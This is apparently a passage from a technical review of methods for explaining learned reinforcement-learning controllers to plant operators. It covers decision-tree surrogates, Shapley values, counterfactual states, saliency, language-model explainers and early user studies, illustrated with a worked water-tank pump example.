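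*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) cites reports from the 1980s that chess experts had difficulty understanding a program that explained itself fully with a complex decision tree. Its own method learns the policy directly as a tree instead of imitating a network. The tree begins as a single leaf, and the method splits a leaf only if the expected gain in reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split occurs and then returns to its starting value. In a simulated robot navigation task, the resulting trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those from an earlier tree-learning method and earned more reward. Operators would be reading the controller itself, so fidelity would not be in question, but developers would have to give up the network.

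### Choosing states with Shapley values

A Shapley value is a feature attribution score from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a policy, the inputs are the players, and an input's score is the average change in the policy's output when that input becomes known. With two inputs, the score for the tank's level is

φ(h) = ½ [v(h) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(h, d) − v(d)]

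Here v is the average output over all states that share the known values, with "on" counted as 1 and "off" as 0. For a level of 2 m and a fall of 1.5 m an hour, with states spread evenly as before, the average output is 0.5 when nothing is known, 0.75 when only one input is known, whichever it is, and 1 when both are known. The level and the rate of fall therefore score 0.25 each.

These scores don't show where the pump would switch. At 2.9 m and a fall of 1.05 m an hour, both scores are again 0.25, but the tank is only 20 cm below the switching level, compared with 2 m in the first state.

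SILVER, a method from Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), nevertheless uses Shapley values to search for boundaries. As Qian and Zhao describe it, the method calculates these scores for many states and groups states with similar scores, one group for each action. It then treats states whose scores are midway between two groups as boundary states and fits a simple formula to them. This could work if the policy's output is a probability that changes gradually from one action to the other, because the scores then change gradually too. If the output is only "on" or "off", the scores can be the same near the boundary and far from it, as the tank example shows.

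The original SILVER handled only two actions and assigned each state the action of the nearest group. Qian and Zhao extended it to more actions by running the policy on each boundary state to get its action. They tested the extension on the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has 9 actions, and *Road Runner*, which has 18. One boundary state for each pair of actions gives 36 states for *Ms. Pac-Man* and 153 for *Road Runner*, which is very little information about policies that the researchers had recorded for 1,000 games.

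*ReShap*, a later method with the same lead author, drops the search for boundary states. It records every state and action in 1,000 games and fits the surrogate to all of them. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe which inputs matter, not to locate the boundary.

The ReShap researchers compared three kinds of surrogate: a decision tree, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression has a formula for each action and takes the action with the highest score. Linear regression has a single formula and rounds its result to the nearest action number. The table gives each surrogate's total reward as a percentage of the original policy's. PPO, DQN and A2C are standard methods for training the policy.

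| Task and training method | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, PPO | About 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, DQN | About 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| *Road Runner*, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| *Road Runner*, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

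Linear regression did badly because action numbers are only labels. For a state halfway between those that call for action 6 and those that call for action 8, the formula produces action 7, which may be unrelated to either.

The *Ms. Pac-Man* results also show that a surrogate can retain the reward and still tell an operator nothing. A separate network had condensed the screen into 16 numbers, and nobody knows what any of them means. One branch of the tree takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The linear formula for the same policy is

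5.68 + 0.764x₁ + 0.557x₂ − 0.170x₄ − 0.419x₆ + 0.105x₇ + 0.190x₉ + 0.0591x₁₀ + 0.0651x₁₁ − 0.892x₁₂ + 0.272x₁₃ − 0.618x₁₅ + 0.266x₁₆

A language model, asked to put the tree's decision into words, wrote that "feature F13 exceeded its root threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs". This sentence is no more informative than the numbers.

LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags, gave more readable results than *Ms. Pac-Man*. The surrogate was the same kind of tree, and the improvement came entirely from the inputs, which are physical quantities. With a redundant speed test removed, one branch of the PPO tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending at 0.1 or faster and is not turning faster than 0.02 in the positive direction. An engineer could check this rule against knowledge of landing.

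The ReShap paper also describes a study with 50 participants. They did the same kind of comprehension task as Qian and Zhao's participants, with a decision tree and four *Ms. Pac-Man* states, and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how long participants took and how often their answers matched the tree. A perfect score would show only that people could follow the tree. It isn't clear which tree the study used. The questions give values, mostly in the thousands, for features 2, 4 and 12, the features near the top of the tree that Qian and Zhao published earlier. The upper levels of ReShap's own tree use other features, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

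### Linear formulas for separate regions

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf is poorly suited to a policy that sets a continuous quantity. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula in each. Each region is a Voronoi cell, which contains all the states closer to its reference state than to any other reference state.

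The method starts with one region and one formula. It runs the policy, assigns each state to its region, and adjusts the formulas to reduce their error. At intervals it follows the policy's path again and checks the average error in each region. If the error becomes too large at a state far enough from the region's reference state, that state becomes the reference for a new region. The method also merges neighbouring regions if their formulas are nearly the same. In the final rounds it adjusts only the formulas.

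The researchers tested this on two tasks with two measurements each. In one, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle. They repeated the extraction 85 times and ran each resulting surrogate 1,000 times. The surrogates earned 12.7 on average, compared with 16.6 for the original policy, and the best had 13 regions. The medians were closer, at 15.4 and 17.0, so a minority of bad runs caused much of the loss. About 13 per cent of runs were outliers, averaging −8.0. The researchers point to some surrogates' failure to steer clear of the pit, the most harmful kind of error, which the overall average obscured.

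The other task was the car in a valley. Here the surrogates did as well as the original policy, averaging 93.5 from 40 extractions, and the best had 32 regions. Deproost and colleagues print all 32 formulas, but an operator would have trouble finding the boundary in them. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the two relevant entries are:

| Reference position and speed | Force |
|---|---|
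| −0.481, −0.015 | 1.125x + 0.788v − 0.440 |
| −0.510, 0.040 | −1.117x + 1.050v + 0.340 |

Neither formula shows when the force changes direction. To find out, a reader has to compare the car's distance from each of the reference states. At position −0.5, the nearest reference state changes when the speed passes 0.008, and the force jumps from almost full reverse to about 0.91 forward. The useful rule is "Near the bottom, push backwards until the car is moving forwards at 0.008, then push forwards", which the reader has to work out from the table.

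Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the edges of the regions are hard to interpret, and for future work they propose regions with edges parallel to the axes, as in a decision tree. They also warn that distance becomes a poor guide when there are many measurements. Developers could draw the regions for two measurements, but an operator of a plant with fifty measurements would need another method.

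### Rules in people's own vocabulary

Concepts that people supply can explain whole policies as well as single decisions like those in the Sokoban experiment. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) let people define predicates, statements that can be true or false in a state. A program translates each recorded state into the predicates that are true in it and treats the policy's action as the correct answer. A second program, ILASP, then searches for the shortest set of rules that gives the recorded actions and not the others.

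In the main test, two robots worked together in a simulated warehouse, collecting requested shelves and returning them afterwards. The predicates described what a robot was carrying and the direction and distance of requested shelves, delivery points and the other robot. For one robot, the program found ten rules. The first was

forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1)

In English, this means "Move forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north." Another rule is to turn right when carrying a requested shelf if a delivery point is at least one cell to the east. An operator could read these translations without knowing anything about the network.

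But even short rules are easy to misread. Veronese and colleagues explain that, under one rule, a robot with no load picks up a requested shelf one cell directly below it. The printed rule requires a requested shelf zero cells to the east and has another condition of zero cells to the south, which together seem to put the shelf in the robot's own cell.

A bigger problem is how little the rules cover. The researchers measure the rules' activation rate, or how often they give the action that the policy took. For the full set of warehouse rules, it rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end, so most of the robots' actions did not follow from the rules. Rules for picking up shelves did much better than rules for moving. The researchers suggest this is because a robot can replace one movement with others, for example by turning left three times instead of right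 once. The vocabulary may also contribute, since no predicate describes which way the robot is facing.

The activation rate is also less strict than fidelity, because it measures how often the rules allow the policy's action without penalising them for allowing others. Rules that permitted every action in every state would score 100 per cent but be useless for prediction.

Veronese and colleagues used the activation rate to test the vocabulary, randomly changing the values in one predicate at a time and recalculating the rate. Changing what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were lowered the rate most, while changing the other robot's position lowered it least. Developers could use the same check to drop unhelpful terms before showing rules to operators. The rules also became less reliable in larger warehouses, although those for picking up shelves stayed fairly reliable.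 Rules extracted from one plant may therefore need retesting after the plant changes.

### A tree for a power grid

The power grid is the system in this section closest to an operator's work. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a policy on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The policy could choose from 219 actions, mostly ways of connecting equipment to different busbars, the conductors inside a substation. Changing these connections redirects power and can relieve an overloaded line without cutting off anyone's power.

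To extract a tree, the researchers recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. The policy gives each action a probability, and for each state they sampled three actions according to these probabilities. They then fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees.

| | Decision tree | Random forest |
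|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 199 | 190,628 |
| Agreement with the policy's preferred action | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Policy's top three actions include the surrogate's | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Average reward (original policy: 4,530) | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Three-week runs completed out of 100 (original policy: 37) | 59 | 59 |

The forest was almost a thousand times larger than the tree but agreed with the policy less often. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the forest fitted the inconsistent labels that sampling produced, while the tree followed the policy's main tendencies.

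Two actions made up a large part of the policy's choices in stressed states. In the published top three levels of the tree, one branch covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always predicts the same action, a change at substation 8. The 78.3 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a surrogate would do by always recommending that change.

Both surrogates earned about 23 per cent more reward than the policy they imitated. The researchers suggest three reasons: training had not fully converged, the policy sometimes chose poor actions at random, and the surrogates learned only from difficult states. If much of the gain came from removing the randomness, making the original policy always take its preferred action might have produced a similar gain.

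The tree's first test is whether a piece of equipment is connected to a given busbar, which a grid operator would understand at once. But scrambling one input at a time showed that the original policy network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. So the tree can give the same action as the network for a different reason. An operator who asked why the network had switched substation 8 would be told about a busbar connection, when the network may have been responding to the load on line 11. If the load changed and the connections stayed the same, the two explanations would lead the operator to expect different actions.

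Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest the tree could be used for decision support or to run the grid with safeguards. If it ran the grid, its tests would be the real reasons for its actions. Its safety would still need checking, because in one simulated run it completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit. If the network stayed in control, an operator who relied on the tree would be wrong about the network's preferred action in more than a fifth of test states, all of them stressed. No operators took part in the study, and a real transmission grid is much larger than the simulated one.

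### Limits of fidelity scores

A surrogate's fidelity is often a poor guide to its reward. For the LunarLander policy trained with DQN, ReShap's tree matched the policy in 78.0 per cent of states but earned less than half the policy's reward. Logistic regression matched it in only 73.0 per cent of states but earned almost twice the policy's reward. Qian and Zhao had already found a *Ms. Pac-Man* surrogate with 82.9 per cent fidelity and poor results, and a *Road Runner* tree with 54.7 per cent fidelity that outperformed its policy.

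Part of the reason is that a controller's mistakes change the states it reaches next. ReShap collects states only while the original policy is in control, so its surrogates are not trained on the situations their own errors create. VIPER reduces this problem by also collecting states while the tree is in control. Researchers who report a fidelity score should therefore state which controller was running when they recorded the states.

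The ReShap paper concludes that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense for choosing a replacement controller, but fidelity matters more to an operator when the original policy stays in service. A surrogate that earns twice the policy's reward must be making different decisions, and someone who learned from it would expect the policy to land better than it does.

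A perfect score can also be trivial. The *Ms. Pac-Man* policy trained with A2C took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with one leaf, and therefore no decision boundary, matched it completely.

Surrogates that perform about equally well may also place the boundary differently. For a CartPole policy trained with PPO, SILVER's formula gives equal weight to the pole's angle and its turning speed. ReShap's formula gives the angle about six and a half times as much weight as the turning speed, although the paper describes the two methods' performance as comparable. The formulas may come from different trained networks, which could explain some of the difference. To find out, researchers would need to apply both methods to one network and test the formulas on states where they disagree.

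Finally, the score may be for a different tree from the one an operator sees. *ReShap* cuts its printed trees to three levels for readability, but reports the fidelity and reward of the full trees. The equivalent for the tank would be to show an operator the single test at 3 m, which is wrong in a quarter of states, next to the 99 per cent score of the 50-leaf tree.

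## Tests without people: showing what would change a single decision

An operator often wants to understand a single decision rather than the whole policy. When a tank is at 3 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour, for example, the operator may only want to know what would make the second pump start. Several methods start from one such state and search for the decision boundary near it, so developers don't need a surrogate that is accurate everywhere. Most of the work described here used learned policies in simulators, and the results concern the explanations themselves, not how well people understood them.

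### Three answers for the tank

At this rate of fall, the pump switches at a level of 1 + 2d = 2.6 m, and an explanation could express this in three ways.

| Statement | What an operator has to see to check it |
|---|---|
| At this rate of fall, the pump starts at 2.6 m | The level reaches 2.6 m while the rate is still 0.8 m an hour |
| At this level, the pump starts if the fall speeds up to 1 m an hour | The rate reaches 1 m an hour while the level is still 3 m |
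| If the fall stays the same, the pump starts in 30 minutes | The pump starts half an hour later |

All of them are correct, but the time forecast is the easiest to check against the plant, because it takes little more than a clock and nobody has to intervene. The statement about the level comes true at the same moment, but the operator has to watch the gauge to notice. The statement about the rate is the hardest to check, because a falling level doesn't stay at 3 m, and an operator might wait weeks to see a rate of 1 m an hour at exactly that level.

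The forecast depends on the level continuing to fall at the same rate. Suppose that after 15 minutes, with the level at 2.8 m, the fall speeds up to 0.9 m an hour. The switching level for that rate is also 2.8 m, so the pump starts at once, 15 minutes early. An operator who had been told only "30 minutes" might conclude that the explanation was wrong. The message should therefore include the assumed rate and change when the rate does. If the rate holds and the pump still hasn't started after 30 minutes, something is wrong with the explanation or the equipment, and the operator finds out on the same shift.

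For a tank, the forecast takes one division, since 0.4 m divided by 0.8 m an hour is half an hour. For a power grid or a patient, developers would need a model of how the state will change, and any errors in that model would carry over into the forecast.

### Searching for the smallest change

For a neural network, a program has to search for the boundary. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as one that differs as little as possible from the actual state but in which the policy takes a different, specified action. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to

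minimise distance(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where s is the actual state, s′ the counterfactual state, a′ the specified action, and π(s′) the action the policy takes in s′.

The result depends on how developers measure distance. If they treat a metre and a metre an hour as equal steps and use ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest boundary state for the tank is a level of 2.92 m and a fall of 0.96 m an hour. Operators would then be told that the pump would have started had the level been 8 cm lower and the fall 0.16 m an hour faster, which is true but awkward. If developers record the level in centimetres instead, the search changes almost only the rate of fall, because a centimetre now counts as much as a metre did. Developers could ask operators which changes they consider small, or change one measurement at a time, as in the table above.

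The nearest state may also be one that could never occur. This is a serious problem when the state is an image, because altering scattered pixels can change a network's output without producing a scene that anyone would recognise. When Olson and colleagues tried an earlier method on Atari games, it filled the pictures with specks like snow. Their own method has four parts:

1. An encoder condenses the image into a short list of numbers, E(s). A second network tries to work out the policy's action probabilities from this list, and training changes the encoder until it can't.
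2. A generator, G, rebuilds the image from E(s) and the action probabilities. Training reduces the average of ‖G(E(s), p) − s‖², the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the real one, where p stands for the probabilities.
3. To explain a decision, the program adjusts the policy network's internal summary of the image in a direction that makes the specified action more probable.
4. The generator then draws the image that goes with the new probabilities.

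Since E(s) contains as little information about the action as possible, the generator has to get that information from the probabilities. The differences between the two images should therefore be those that matter to the decision. In one *Space Invaders* example, the policy moves left and shoots, and the counterfactual image has one fewer enemy, which leads the policy to move right.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) treats the task as image translation. It groups states by the action the policy takes, then trains a network to convert images from one group to another while leaving irrelevant features alone. The groups are the regions on either side of a decision boundary, but a converted image may land well inside the new region instead of just across the boundary. Such an image shows a change that is enough to alter the action, but not the smallest change that would. With either method, developers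 should feed the generated image back to the policy to confirm that the action changes.

Olson and colleagues intended their method for acceptance testing, in which a user replays a policy's behaviour, stops at important moments and asks for counterfactuals. They left the long-term effects of decisions for later work. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that methods for control policies generally have this gap, because they take their definition of a counterfactual from classifiers, where each decision is separate, although a controller's states follow one another in time. Unlike the tank forecast, the state at 2.92 m and 0.96 m an hour doesn't reflect this order, so the operator has to judge whether the tank is likely to pass through it.

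Some researchers use "counterfactual" to mean a change to the policy's actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the sequence of actions closest to the policy's own that would have led to a better outcome. For a variable-speed pump, the method might show that running it slightly faster from noon would have kept the tank above 2 m. This helps an operator judge the policy's performance, but it doesn't show when the policy will switch.

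### Asking a controller "when" and "why not"

The idea of putting such questions to a controller in ordinary language goes back to *Improving Robot Controller Transparency through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah. Their program answered questions such as "When will you do X?" and "Why didn't you do Y?" by filling in sentence templates with predicates, the same kind of true-or-false statements that later researchers used for the warehouse robots. Applied to the tank, the approach would work roughly like this:

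1. Record many states together with the policy's action in each.
2. Translate each state into the predicates that are true in it, such as "level below 3 m" or "less than two hours from the low limit".
3. For "When do you start the second pump?", find the shortest combination of predicates that is true in every state where the pump is on and false in the others.
4. For "Why haven't you started it?", compare the present state with that combination and report what is missing.

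The program would find the two-hour rule if it had the right vocabulary. It searches for states in which the policy takes the action, so its answers describe the decision boundary.

The answer can only be as exact as the vocabulary. Suppose the only predicates are "level below 3 m" and "falling faster than 0.5 m an hour". If the level is falling at 0.6 m an hour, both are true at 2.9 m, when the pump is off, and at 2 m, when it is on. No combination of these predicates can separate the two states, so this program, like the Sokoban one, should report that its vocabulary is incomplete.

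### Choosing which moments to show

Developers can also pick examples from recorded operation, so the plant has reached every state they show. Olson and colleagues describe two well-known ways to choose them. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, ranks states by importance, defined as the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. Sandy Huang and colleagues, also in 2018, looked for critical states, in which one action's Q-value is clearly higher than all the others.

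Neither method is designed to find boundaries, and with two actions both tend to select states away from them. For the tank, importance is the absolute value of D, which VIPER also uses as a weight. The burst main, with a D of 2, would rank high, and any state on the boundary would rank last. An operator who watched the selected moments would learn that the policy starts the pump in an emergency, which most operators would already have assumed.

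The methods can give different results when there are three actions. Suppose the Q-values are 10 for starting the pump, 9.9 for opening the link to the neighbouring tank and 0 for waiting. The state is important, because the worst action's Q-value is 10 lower than the best's, but it isn't critical, because the pump is barely better than the link. It is very close to the boundary between pump and link. To find such states, developers could sort by the gap between the two highest Q-values, smallest first. Or they could search the log for consecutive records in which the action changed, such as "off" at 2.61 m and "on" at 2.59 m. This needs no Q-values, but it can find only the parts of the boundary that the plant has already crossed.

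Importance also reflects only what the reward measures. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore train a separate estimate of the future cost of breaking safety limits. They call a state safety-critical if the estimate for an action the policy chooses there exceeds a threshold. For the tank, a state on the decision boundary might be safe, with two hours to spare, while one far from it might be dangerous. Shefin and colleagues report risk-estimation errors below 33.5 per cent in two simulated tasks. If errors approached that figure at a plant, the threshold would need a generous margin.

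### Hand-made states for a compressed-air system

Developers can make up informative states instead of waiting for them to occur. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues did this in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), with a policy that controls a tool factory's compressed-air supply. The factory has one fixed-speed compressor and two variable-speed ones. The policy receives the system pressure, a forecast of air demand 5 to 25 seconds ahead, and each compressor's present output. The researchers trained it in a simulator they had set up with measurements from the factory. On a representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

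They then held the pressure at a chosen value, such as 7.9 bar, raised the forecast demand in steps from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the policy's output at each step. In a simpler version with one variable-speed compressor, the output rose smoothly. With three compressors, it jumped at certain demand levels, which the researchers attribute to the policy bringing in another compressor.

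Each jump marks a point on a decision boundary, expressed in quantities that operators already use. Bezold and colleagues treat the jumps as evidence that the policy behaves plausibly, but it would take little extra work to turn them into a table listing, for each pressure, the demand at which the next compressor starts. A plant's own engineers could probably repeat this method more easily than any other in this section, because it requires only giving the policy inputs and reading its outputs.

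The version with the longest forecast has nine inputs, and sweeping ten values of each would take a billion states, so someone has to decide which inputs to vary. Some hand-made states may also lie outside the policy's competence limit. Three of the five pressures in the test were above the system's upper limit of 8 bar. It is useful to know what a policy does in such states, provided that operators don't mistake the result for normal behaviour. The network also has a memory component, so its output can depend on earlier states, and developers who test such a policy should record what history they gave it.

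The researchers also calculated Shapley values. Pressure had the highest average score in every fully trained version, usually followed by the first value in the demand forecast. Across nine combinations of low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high demand, low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down. A compressor operator would agree with this but still not know when the next machine starts. The scores also explain only the compressors' total output, so they can't explain a decision to move work from one machine to another while keeping the total the same.

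In one comparison, after only five rounds of training, one compressor's current output, rather than the pressure, had the highest Shapley score. Bezold and colleagues conclude that such scores are informative only once a policy has learned sensible behaviour. But the scores may have accurately described a bad policy, and finding bad policies is one of the main reasons to test.

### Why saliency does not locate the boundary

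Gradient saliency measures how much an output would change if one input changed very slightly. Bezold and colleagues averaged it over 800 random states and again found that pressure ranked first. They recommend it for ranking inputs, not for explaining individual decisions in detail.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, did use it to follow individual decisions. They trained a policy to fly one simulated aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the policy can turn left by 5 degrees, turn right by 5 degrees or keep its heading. Their saliency score for each input is

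∂Q_max / ∂s

which is the slope of the highest Q-value with respect to that input. During a sample flight, the scores for the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed close to it, and the score for the distance to the target rose afterwards. The researchers interpret this as the policy shifting its priority from safety to reaching the target.

The tank shows what is wrong with this interpretation. Many pairs of Q-values give the same boundary, and one such pair is

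Q(off) = 10h and Q(on) = 9h + 2d + 1

The difference is 2d − h + 1, as before. At a level of 3 m and a fall of 0.8 m an hour, Q(off) is 30 and Q(on) is 29.6, so the pump stays off.

| | Level | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (slope of the highest Q-value) | 10 | 0 |
| Slope of the gap D | −1 | 2 |
| Change that would bring the tank to the boundary | 0.4 m lower | 0.2 m an hour faster |

The saliency score for the rate of fall is zero, although a faster fall of 1 m an hour would reach the boundary. Saliency measures only an input's effect on the winning Q-value, and in this example the rate of fall affects only the other one. Most of the high score for the level comes from a term that raises both Q-values together and has almost no effect on the choice.

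The slope of the gap shows which inputs favour which action. To find the boundary, developers also need the size of the gap. Here D is −0.4, and dividing 0.4 by each slope gives the changes in the last row. The calculation is exact only because the tank's formula is linear. For a network it gives a first guess, which developers should check by running the policy on either side of the estimated boundary.

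In the aircraft example, a high score for the zone's coordinates means that the expected reward would change if the zone moved, but the aircraft might still make the same turn. If the zone stayed in the middle of the square throughout training, as the task description suggests, the network had no examples of other positions to learn from, so the slope would depend largely on how it happened to extrapolate. An air traffic controller would probably find it more useful to know how close the aircraft comes to the zone before the policy turns it. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add counterfactual explanations.

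Other researchers have found similar problems with saliency maps of images. Olson and colleagues cite Atrey and others, who concluded that saliency maps of game-playing policies could mislead people and shouldn't be used as explanations on their own. They also cite a study by Adebayo and others, in which some techniques produced the same maps after the researchers had randomised the model's parameters. A map that stays the same after this change can't show much about where the original model changes its decision.

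### Language models that put answers into words

Operators can't be expected to know whether their question calls for Shapley values, a simulation or a search for a counterfactual state. A language model can choose the method and describe the result without the fixed sentence templates that Hayes and Shah used. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a learned policy that controls two pumps in a simulated plant with four connected tanks. The policy has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels.

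The system divides the work among several instances of a language model. One reads the question and selects a tool and its inputs, such as the time and the pump voltage. The tool calculates Shapley values, breaks down the expected reward by objective and time, or simulates an alternative course of action. If the question calls for a new control rule, another instance writes the code, and others check and debug it. A final instance describes the results in a short paragraph. The numbers come from the tool's calculations, so the language model doesn't have to infer the policy's reasons on its own.

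Kim and colleagues generated 90 questions and tested ten times whether language models chose the right tool for each. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5 per cent of the time with a few examples in its instructions, and 96.6 per cent without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7 per cent with examples and 85.0 per cent without. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of the questions without error. These are good results, but they measure only whether the system runs the intended tool, and real operators may phrase their questions in ways that are harder for the system to interpret.

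A question can also reach the intended tool and still receive an answer to something else. When a user asks for more "conservative" control, the system smooths the policy's actions with the formula

new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

where α is less than 1. If the pump is at 4 volts, the policy calls for 6, and α is 0.3, the new voltage is 4.6. To an operator, "conservative" might mean keeping more water in reserve, which gentler changes in voltage don't necessarily achieve.

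The only alternatives TalkToAgent simulates are changes to the action. It can show what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts, but it has no tool that searches for the state in which the policy itself would choose 2.5 volts. An operator who asks when the policy will slow the pump down needs a different system.

A language model's explanation can sound equally convincing whether or not the results support it. In one published example, a user asks what would happen if a simple on-off rule replaced the policy for 200 seconds, with pump 1 responding to tank 1 and pump 2 to tank 2. The rule performs badly in simulation, and the answer attributes this to "aggressive switching" of the pumps. But the Shapley values for the same period suggest that the learned policy uses pump 1 mainly to correct tank 2 and pump 2 mainly to correct tank 1, so the rule may have failed because it paired each pump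 with the wrong tank. An experienced process engineer might notice this, but a newcomer would probably accept the explanation.

Errors in the tools also carry over into the text. Kim and colleagues corrected a mistake in their Shapley calculation after producing one of their figures. The correction slightly changed the scores and the accompanying explanation, but they report that the main conclusions still hold. They judged the quality of the wording themselves and did not test it on operators.

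*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) later took a similar approach, but its explanations come from surrogates made of if-then rules. The surrogates are fitted to a single state, a region or the whole range of states, and a language model identifies which of these the user is asking about. In a test with 1,000 generated questions, small models with at most 4 billion parameters recognised every question about a single state or the whole range, but some mistook questions about a region for a series of questions about single states. This matters for decision boundaries because a question such as "When does the pump start on a busy evening?" is about a region.

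Yin and colleagues' main example is a pendulum on a cart, with a controller that was designed by engineers rather than learned. GPT-5.2 turned the surrogate's rules into a fluent paragraph. Under one rule, the controller applies a positive force when the pendulum is almost still and leans in the positive direction. The paragraph describes the controller as "pushing right or left depending on whether the pendulum leans negatively or positively". Read in order, this pairs a positive lean with a push to the left, which contradicts the rule if positive means right, as it usually does. The problem may only be careless word order, but an operator could get the direction backwards.

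Their other example is a learned policy that steers a small robot around obstacles. The rules accounted for 74 to 80 per cent of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24 to 29 per cent for LIME, a common method that fits a linear formula around one state. But the researchers explained only the absolute difference between the two wheel speeds, which is the same for left and right turns, so the rules could not show a user which way the robot would turn, however they were worded. Both examples used simulated users.

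Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to keep explanations faithful by restricting what the language model receives. They fit a decision tree to the policy and give the model only a description of the task and the tests along the branch that applies to the current state. Their policies were hand-written, so they could compare the explanations with the true goals. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, a person scored 20 explanations of each kind. For one strategy and type of goal, the tree-based explanations identified the goal every time, but GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in only 40 per cent of cases. Its accuracy rose to 75 per cent when it received examples of states and actions instead of the branch. The branch led to better predictions in the other five comparisons, so the method is promising, but the language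 model can explain a policy's goal correctly and still fail to predict its next action.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that lay participants had difficulty spotting invented facts, so developers can't leave the checking to readers. A program can test a sentence like "The pump starts at 2.6 m at this rate of fall" by running the policy at 2.61 m and 2.59 m before the operator sees the message. There is no such test for "The policy is balancing safety and efficiency", so a system for operators would do better to leave out sentences like that.

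## Experiments with lay participants

Testing whether people understand an explanation requires an experiment with people, even if a program can check that the explanation matches the policy. Many experiments on learned policies have used lay participants, usually students or online volunteers, who watch an agent (the character or robot that the policy controls) play a simple game. In some experiments, participants predict what the agent will do, find out why it failed or choose between two versions of it. In others, they only rate how clear the explanation seemed.

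### Early experiments, 2019 to 2021

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, on 124 people at Oregon State University. The study excluded anyone majoring in computer science and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Participants watched a learned policy play a small war game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted the target before seeing the policy's choice. One group was also shown saliency maps, one reward bars, one both, and one neither.

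Reward bars come from a method called reward decomposition. The policy learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The game's six types included damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The water tank might have two types, penalties for a low level and the cost of running the pump. With the tank at 3 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour, the bars might show that starting the second pump would save 2.6 in penalties and cost 3 in running. The total is −0.4, the same D as before, so the second pump stays off. An operator could see from the bars which costs produced the decision, but not the water level at which they would balance.

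At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic concepts. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither, but neither display was enough by itself. Reward bars also helped a few people find a flaw in the agent. Its random moves during training had sometimes hit friendly units, and it still expected large penalties for hitting them after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. The researchers assigned displays to whole sessions, not to individuals, so differences between sessions may explain part of the result.

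Prediction accuracy, by contrast, varied widely from one decision point to another. No display was consistently best, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant with no display correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both displays tried to use everything they had seen and got it wrong. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. So people can describe a policy's goals and still be unable to predict its actions, perhaps because prediction also requires knowing where the policy switches from one option to another.

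Two smaller studies relied on ratings and completion times. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a neural network, each able to control CartPole. Participants worked out by hand what each would do in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret and use. The researchers had already simplified the network's weights, and participants who later saw the full version said they would have given up. As in the ReShap study, the task tested only whether people could follow a model they had in front of them.

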